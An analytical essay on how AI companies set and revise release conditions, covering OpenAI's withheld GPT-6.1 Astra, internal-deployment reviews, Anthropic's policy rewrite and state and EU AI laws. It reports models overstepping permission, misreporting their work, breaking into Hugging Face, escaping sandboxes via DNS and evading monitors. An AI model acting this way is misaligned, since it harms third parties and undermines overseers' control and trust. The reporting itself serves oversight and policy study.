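OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and announced on 28 September that it would not. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

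The model was also less likely than its predecessors to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. A coding agent that lacks a password it needs, for example, could stop and ask the user, or search the computer until it finds one. Training that rewards the agent only for finishing the job favours the search. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to investigate why the new model had become worse at staying within limits and to keep refining the underlying model.

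OpenAI did not publish the bar or say by how much the model had missed it. Its framework mentions following instructions as one claim that could support the case that a model is safe, but does not specify how often a model must follow them. Jain's statement did not identify who had made the decision. Under the framework, the company's leadership would have made it after advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

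Outsiders mainly had to take OpenAI's word for the evidence. In a simulation, the UK AI Security Institute had found an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. That finding makes problems with the next model more plausible, but it is not evidence of how serious they were. OpenAI disclosed the fault despite having a commercial reason to keep quiet, which makes its account more credible.

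Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to customers, with stronger safeguards, after concluding that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest threshold it had published. The framework allows this, because a model that crosses a capability threshold requires more protection but can still be released. The model OpenAI withheld had failed to meet an unpublished standard, so a reader who knew only the published thresholds would probably have guessed wrong about which model the company would hold back.

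For both Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, the company used its general judgment to be more cautious than its published thresholds required. Discretion is more useful when it adds caution, because a threshold can miss a dangerous model. It is hard to tell from these cases how well the companies use their discretion overall, because they tend to announce the models they hold back and have little reason to announce that they nearly held one back and then released it.

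### Models that stay inside the company

Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra from customers did not settle what OpenAI's own staff could do with it. Jain told reporters that development should be safe inside the company too, but described the "extremely high bar" as applying to models OpenAI ships to users. A condition on public release usually leaves this gap, because a company can comply with it and still use a model that fails the condition internally, whether to write code, run experiments or help train its successor.

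An unreleased model can harm outsiders who don't use it, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. Transformer quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the break-in to an aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight. It also reports that by June, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A model that introduced subtle errors while writing that much code could affect most of the company's work before anyone had to decide whether to release it.

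Anthropic covers some internal models in its risk reports, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it starts using one between reports, it has to explain the decision in the next report and discuss whether it still looks reasonable. This review could teach the company something about its judgement, but it comes too late to prevent a bad decision.

OpenAI has gone further towards conditions on internal use, accepting delays and extra expense for models that no customer was using. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have critical hacking ability and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, paused internal work on the model until its environments met stricter security standards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI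 also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by 20%.

In November the company set out a general procedure in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model has to pass a safety review before it can move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. 日本時事新聞 gives details of each stage:

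| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's strongest models try to break out |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring | Does the model evade restrictions? How does it behave in replays of real coding work? |
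| External deployment | The accounts and tools that customers give it | Alignment, misuse filters and later investigations | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

Alignment here means how well a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI relies on it more as a model gains more access, since an employee's assistant cannot do much useful work on an isolated computer. The move from research to internal deployment is therefore a large step, and OpenAI describes it as a major change in risk. A review at that point covers some of the risks that a condition on public release misses.

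How much of the gap it closes depends on who conducts the review and what counts as passing. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but does not promise that the group will review each one. It also gives no pass mark for the tests before internal deployment. Outsiders can learn which kinds of checks the company runs, but not whether a particular model should have passed.

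In an incident on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring worked well but the company was slow to stop a training run. The model being trained had exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for about two and a half hours. In August, the company had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If that rule applied to this run, staff exceeded the limit by roughly two hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

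Some employees doubt that such measures are enough. The Indian magazine Business Today summarised an Axios report of November 2026, which drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some staff thought the companies could still fix the problems with their unreleased models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They worried that models were learning to get around safety restrictions to earn higher scores in training, and that some models were concealing their reasoning. Some staff also feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety.

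The report does not show how common these views are, and anonymous employees may be wrong about the danger. But they know more about the unreleased models than almost anyone outside their companies, so their concerns deserve some weight. OpenAI replied that it had introduced safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, and that it might hold back releases even at a commercial cost.

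Anthropic's point is a reason not to set stricter conditions for releasing a model to customers than for letting staff use it. The stricter the release condition, the more of a company's best models will stay inside the company, where fewer outsiders can examine them. The company can also keep using those models to build better ones. If it earns less from sales as a result, it may put even more of its computing into internal research.

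Applying the same test before internal use would not be a simple remedy. OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model because staff were using it under supervision. If a rule had kept the model in isolation until it passed every release test, customers might have been the ones to find those failures. It would be better to let a few people use a new model on limited tasks, with monitoring, and to require a separate decision before giving it access to code or training systems. The imagined company's rule has no such provisions, so if the filter keeps a model off the market, engineers can still use it to help train the next one.

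## Changing or waiving the condition

The imagined company's executives have another argument for releasing the model on Thursday. A rival has been selling a comparable model with a weaker filter since the spring, so attackers can already get help elsewhere, and waiting may lose the company customers without making anyone much safer. Some companies anticipate this argument with a clause in their safety frameworks that lets them relax a requirement when a competitor is careless. A company without such a clause has to keep the requirement, break it or rewrite it.

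### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements when a rival is careless, but only under four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

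If the imagined company had the same clause, it would easily meet the last limit, because its rival's filter is weaker. The limit on overall risk is harder to meet. Suppose the rival's filter stops 80% of attackers and the company's stops 90%. While only the rival's model is on sale, 20% of attackers get help. Once both are on sale, attackers can try each in turn, and if the filters fail independently, 28% get help from at least one (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). That is 40% more successful attackers, even though the company's filter fails half as often as its rival's. If the same tricks beat both filters, the increase could be close to zero. The company would need to try the same attacks on both models to estimate the increase, and it would still have to decide how large an increase is "meaningful". Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has announced an adjustment, but OpenAI judges whether it has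 met the other limits.

Anthropic's older policies also had an escape clause, in a footnote. According to GovAI, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. The 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The 2024 clause made Anthropic's commitments much more conditional, because careless competitors are far more common than imminent catastrophes.

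The current policy reverses the direction. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax, and it now starts with looser ones that it promises to tighten in three scenarios. Anthropic sets them out in an appendix:

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
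| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

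"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the first two promises had little effect until Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it met that threshold. They are still hard to trigger, because Anthropic is committed to a delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, and if it is unsure, it uses its best judgement. It took the opposite approach to the risk of biological weapons, adding safeguards when it could not rule out the danger.

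The word "all" makes the second promise especially hard to trigger. If Anthropic had five such competitors and were 90% confident in each one's safety argument, independently of the others, it would be only 59% confident in all five. The first promise can lapse while the danger remains, because Anthropic may stop waiting once a rival catches up.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. The new policy, which took effect on 24 February, drops this commitment and the duty to pause that came with it. It relies instead on public risk reports, a roadmap of goals, and recommendations for the whole industry.

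Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but some of its promises about future models became recommendations. The most important of these promises was to secure models against theft by state-backed hackers, roughly what the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic also dropped the threshold for automating entry-level research and the duty to write an affirmative case that came with it. It had just found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold.

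Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, but it had a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same. The other reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that no company could meet alone. RAND describes its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its own higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

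Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, gave a longer defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the old policy had worked well for protecting against jailbreaks. A robust filter needs engineers to build it into products, staff to handle complaints about false alarms and requests for exemptions, and partner companies to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common target. He thought it had worked less well for security against state attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing development to a similar degree. He concluded that a commitment motivates people best when its target is ambitious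 but achievable.

This is a good argument against setting a research team an impossible deadline, but a weaker one against a promise to pause, which is meant to stop a company from building something it cannot yet make safe. Karnofsky answered that a company pausing alone would do little good. He expected such a company to look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the politics of the time, while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in future, but he had very little confidence that anyone could specify the circumstances in advance, because so much depends on the political mood and on whom the evidence would persuade.

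Many readers saw the change as a broken promise. One critic commented that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the promise to pause, and that some had made career decisions because of that promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he said he had always expected large changes to such a new kind of policy, and he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what to whom. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

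Anthropic can only partly defend removing the commitment by pointing to the old escape clause. The clause shows that the commitment was never unconditional, as a careful reader could have known. But it let Anthropic lower its safeguards only when a competitor was at or near a threshold without equivalent protection, and it came with a duty to lobby for regulation. Anthropic did not invoke the clause. It removed the commitment in anticipation of a situation in which careful developers pause while careless ones race ahead, which, according to its current policy, "has not yet arisen". A better defence is that Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy and amended it openly.

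Researchers at GovAI disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the third option because the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They were not very worried about losing the promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That forecast is reasonable, but it supports the critics' complaint that people who believed the promise had been misled.

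GovAI's analysis still raised several concerns. Without the promise, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and a risk report admitting this would alarm the public less than a pause would. Other companies might also weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return. xAI dropped its two numerical limits four months later, which fits this concern, though there is no evidence that Anthropic's example was the reason. The analysis also noted that Anthropic could have made less demanding promises that did not depend on what rivals did and would not have required it to fall behind, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed any model above a set level of capability.

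### Why each company releases

A small example shows why rivals matter so much to this argument. Two developers each have a model that has failed its test, and each has to decide whether to hold it back. The first number in each cell is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's:

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

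The company and its rival face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. By releasing, the company gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival releases. Releasing is therefore better whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both release and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited.

A conditional promise can change the result. Suppose each developer holds back only while the other does, and releases as soon as it notices a breach. A developer that breaks its promise gets 4 if the breach goes unnoticed and 2 if the other developer notices and responds. If breaches go unnoticed with probability q, it can expect 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q. Holding back gives it 3, so it does better to keep its promise if breaches go unnoticed less than half the time.

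The same calculation applies if the rival always notices a breach but takes time to do so. Breaking the promise is then the better choice if the head start lasts for more than half of the period that matters. The limit also depends on the value of releasing alone. If that were 6 instead of 4, keeping the promise would be the better choice only if a breach went unnoticed less than a quarter of the time. False alarms also lower the limit. If there is a 20% chance that one side wrongly suspects the other and both end up releasing, holding back is worth only 2.8, and the limit falls from 50% to 40%.

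Rivals will notice a public release within hours. They may take much longer to notice that the released model's filter is poor, and they may never learn that a competitor has trained a more dangerous model or used it for internal research. So reciprocal promises are more likely to hold for launches than for training and internal use. Outside evaluators with access to several companies could help, because a rival might trust their report that everyone had kept their promises even if it could not see the evidence.

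Karnofsky rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. In the example, a company in second place might value a joint pause at 1.5 instead of 3, because the pause would keep it in second place. It would then release even if rivals noticed every breach, since releasing would get it at least 2. A reciprocal promise would not stop such a company, so somebody else would have to compel it or pay it to stop.

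The payoff for waiting alone may also be higher than it looks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible companies can start a "Race to the Top". He writes that when recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. If staff and customers reward a company enough to raise its payoff for waiting alone from 1 to 2.5, it does better by waiting even when its rival releases. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, which makes the effect plausible for practices that require little sacrifice but is a much weaker guide to delays that make a company lose its lead.

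The example includes only the two developers' payoffs. If an unsafe release could kill people with no stake in either company, the public might be far better off when both hold back, even if the companies are nearly indifferent. The payoffs therefore give little reason to think the companies should release, even though they are a reason to expect it.

### How small increases add up

A company that expects its rivals to release anyway may ask only how much risk its own model would add. Suppose the total risk from AI models starts at 100 and two companies take turns to release. Each release adds 10% to the risk that already exists, which the company responsible considers modest:

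| Release | Company | Increase over the previous total | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 10% | 110 |
| 2 | Second | 10% | 121 |
| 3 | First | 10% | 133 |
| 4 | Second | 10% | 146 |
| 5 | First | 10% | 161 |

After five releases the total has risen by 61%, but a rule that prohibited increases of more than 15% would not have stopped any of them. If the companies had measured each increase from the original 100, the rule would have stopped the second release, which would have taken the total to 21% above that figure.

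Because OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, it can lower its safeguards towards those of a careless developer, but not below them. The careless developer therefore sets the lower limit, and if it weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI may be able to make another adjustment. A cap on the sum of all adjustments since a fixed date would limit how far OpenAI could follow.

Anthropic relies on disclosure as well as the approval of its board and trust. If it considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, it has to describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This should make it hard for Anthropic to overlook how these risks add up, but no level of total risk requires it to stop.

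### Revisions before a deadline

Anthropic had loosened its policy earlier, sometimes shortly before a requirement would have applied. Older versions of the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so the ASL-4 tests were due by the time it had an ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, saying that capabilities did not fall into neat levels and that the promise added needless complexity. In May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4, and the 2026 policy no longer specified future levels.

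The second change came on 14 May 2025, days before the release of Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic now also excluded other sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state had compromised. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. That may be right, but according to Karnofsky, people at Anthropic had interpreted the security standard in different ways, one achievable but not very ambitious and the other too ambitious to meet. Excluding the attackers who were hardest to stop moved the standard towards the achievable interpretation just as Anthropic had to meet it.

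Neither change was a breach, because Anthropic amended its policy before the requirement applied and listed the amendments publicly. But a company would act the same way whether it was correcting a bad rule or about to fail a good one. A waiting period would help distinguish the two cases. If changes that loosen a policy took effect only after three months, Anthropic would have had to meet the old security standard for Claude Opus 4 or delay its release until August. Changes that tighten the policy could still take effect immediately.

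Anthropic has also admitted to falling short of its policy as written. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, which hardly matters, and, more seriously, that others had lacked basic elicitation techniques. That month it also extended the normal interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It now has to describe noteworthy departures from its safety practices in its risk reports. This is better than no disclosure, but it covers only departures that Anthropic notices and considers noteworthy.

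### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's rewrite

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different fault, a policy that did not cover the danger. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI was responsible. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

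OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical. Its monitoring had focused on frontier training runs and internal use, which it considered the riskiest activities, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. After the break-in, OpenAI paused all research-cluster runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

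Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the framework OpenAI began rewriting in August dated from 2023. According to the article, OpenAI described the new measures as part of a wider tightening, not solely a response to the break-in. OpenAI was still using the old version when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December. Its November account of how it manages risk describes stricter reviews for internal models but does not replace the framework. OpenAI has therefore changed its practice faster than its written commitments, whereas Anthropic changed its commitments in February and kept its existing safeguards. Tightening practice first is clearly better for safety in the short run, but staff and outsiders cannot easily hold OpenAI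 to measures it has not promised to keep. A company under pressure could also drop such measures more quietly than it could amend its framework.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in late July. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking that could have required the pause.

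### Checks inside the company

Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, and the company issued eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. Several of these revisions tightened the policy, and nobody outside the company knows what the board refused, so the number of revisions does not show that the board is lenient.

Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. The trust can learn from these reviews and briefings that a decision was bad, but it usually cannot veto a release.

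Employees are most likely to notice a secret breach. Anthropic lets them report one to someone other than the responsible scaling officer, including a board member if the report concerns that officer. It promises to investigate, to protect employees from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are sensible, but if the company removes a rule, employees no longer have a breach of it to report.

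Fewer employees may now have the information they need. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted risk reports. Anthropic now promises that access to at least 200 people and gives the others a lightly redacted version. It made the change because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. A leak could be dangerous, but employees who cannot see the crucial evidence are unlikely to object to how the company used it.

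Outside reviewers can tell the public that a decision was wrong even if it broke no rule. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish anything except confidential information. However, the chief executive has normally approved a report by the time their comments are due. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report.

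A full outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research counts as highly capable, so this requirement can now apply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also includes Claude's review of part of the assessment. That review may have caught some mistakes, but a Claude model is not an independent reviewer of a report on the risks of Claude models.

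Outsiders have had trouble establishing who does the checking at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. A framework could prevent such disputes by specifying which team does the work and requiring the company to announce any change.

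### Delays that no condition required

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks did not come from any of these clauses. Amodei wrote, in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. He did not attribute it to either scenario in which the policy requires a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had chosen to delay the training "for more than a month". The decision therefore came before the company announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

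If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead. But it still released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers would not have noticed a slowdown. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement, but that does not show that investors liked the delay. A major index was adding the company at that day's close, so funds that track the index had to buy the shares regardless of the essay.

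Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. This is a fair objection to treating the delay as evidence, but Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A more serious problem is that Anthropic has not said what result would be satisfactory, so even an observer with full access in January could not tell whether the company had met its own standard.

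The other measure Anthropic announced in November is closer to a release condition. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, although work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The rule covers internal use, which conditions on public release usually do not cover. Because the period is fixed, executives cannot shorten it by interpreting a test generously.

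The rule sets a two-week waiting period, not a test that the model must pass. Unless someone decides otherwise, a model becomes available on the fifteenth day whether it looks dangerous or harmless during the wait. Evaluators have time to find problems, but the rule does not specify which findings would extend the wait. The effect on Anthropic's pace should be small. If it trained a model covered by the rule every three months, the wait would apply about 15% of the time, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

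The exemption will be hard to enforce, because a model that improves the software for running safety experiments may also speed up experiments on capabilities. Anthropic itself decides what the exemption covers, but Amodei reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could inspect records of what a new model did in its first two weeks, which would be much easier than judging whether six weeks of security work had been enough.

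Karnofsky's case for flexibility left room for voluntary restraint of this kind, and both measures are some evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down alone. They are weaker evidence about what it would do if waiting threatened its survival, which is when a binding condition would matter most. Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment and hopes to formalise these steps over time. As long as the rule stays outside the scaling policy, Anthropic can drop it without the board approval that a change to the policy would need.

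## Turning the condition into law

Nobody outside Anthropic has the power to hold it to its 14-day rule. A legislature can create that power in four main ways. It can make developers publish a safety framework, make them follow the framework they published, set a standard that their models must meet, or forbid a release until an official approves it. One law can combine several of these. The imagined company's position on Thursday would be different under each:

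| Legal design | Who writes the test | Can the company release on Thursday? | What officials must prove to punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | The company | Yes, if it has published its policy and described the model honestly | That a document is missing or misleading |
| Follow the published framework | The company | Not without breaking its own rule, unless it rewrites the rule first | That the filter failed the company's test |
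| Meet a legal standard | Legislators, regulators or courts | Only if the filter is good enough in law, whatever the company's policy | That the filter falls short of the standard |
| Obtain permission | A regulator, under criteria in a statute | Not until the regulator approves | That the company had no approval |

Officials have the hardest job under a legal standard, because they have to show that a filter is inadequate, usually with evidence that the company holds. Under a licensing law, they only have to show that the company had no licence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023. None of the frontier-model laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires a licence. China comes closer. Providers of public chatbots there have to register with the internet regulator,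 which in practice tests the chatbots before launch, largely for political content.

### Drug approval and the burden of proof

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid and killed more than 100 people. No law had required it to test the product for safety. Officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the drug an "elixir", which meant it contained alcohol, and it didn't. If the label had said "solution", they would have had no case. Similarly, a law that only requires honest documents can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous product that it describes accurately.

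In 1938, Congress began requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress reversed this default, so a new drug now stays off the market unless the agency approves it. The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works as well as evidence that it is safe.

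The default matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for AI safeguards. Suppose the law allowed a filter to let through at most 1 attack in 1,000, and a company's filter stopped all 60 attacks in a test. That result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 1 in 20. If officials had to prove that the filter was inadequate, the release would go ahead, because they would have no failures to point to. The same result would delay the release if the company had to prove that the filter was adequate, since that would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

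Requiring a licence also affects how much evidence companies gather. A company has a reason to run the 3,000 trials if it needs approval, since missing results count against it, but if it fears only a later lawsuit, it has some reason to limit its testing, because a bad result could be used against it in court.

Drug approval is slow, though. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. Anthropic released models 48 days apart in September and November 2026, and at that pace a company would have six newer models ready by the end of a ten-month review. An AI regulator would have to work much faster or approve whole families of models at once. It would also have to keep checking after approval, because attackers can find and share a way around a filter within days, whereas bacteria can take years to evolve resistance to a drug.

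### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require companies to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act sets a legal standard, although companies supply much of the standard's content.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Same | Same | General-purpose models, with extra duties usually starting above 10²⁵ operations |
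| Companies with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Any provider of such a model in the EU |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model | Same, and file a disclosure statement | Same as New York, and hire an independent auditor every year | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
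| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office for filings | Attorney General; a state agency for filings | European Commission |
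| Power to stop a release | None in the act | None based on safety | None based on safety | Yes |

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. No result in the report prevents a release. The imagined company could truthfully report that testers had beaten its filter twice, and only its own framework would stop it from releasing the model.

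The law also applies to some internal use. A framework has to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", and large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of the risk from internal use. They do not need a reply before they continue.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the incident fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, might well not qualify. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

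New York's law follows California's closely but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and nobody has to examine the model. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the cost of running the scheme. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration.

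Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It had passed the state's two chambers by 52 votes to 5 and 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Its main addition is the annual audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

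This gives outsiders a much better chance of learning about a breach, though probably not before the release. At the pace of Anthropic's autumn launches, a company could release seven models between one audit and the next. The auditor also does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that promised very little could pass by keeping its promise.

A bill in Congress would come closer to a legal standard than anything the three states have adopted. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire federally licensed verifiers to assess whether the developers' frameworks and safeguards achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day.

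### The European standard

The AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The model's provider must then assess and mitigate that risk, whether or not it has promised to do so.

The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes the powers the European Commission gained on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the provider if it refuses. It may also negotiate first, and if the provider offers safety commitments during those talks, the Commission can make them binding. This fairly directly addresses the problem that companies can otherwise drop their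 promises on their own.

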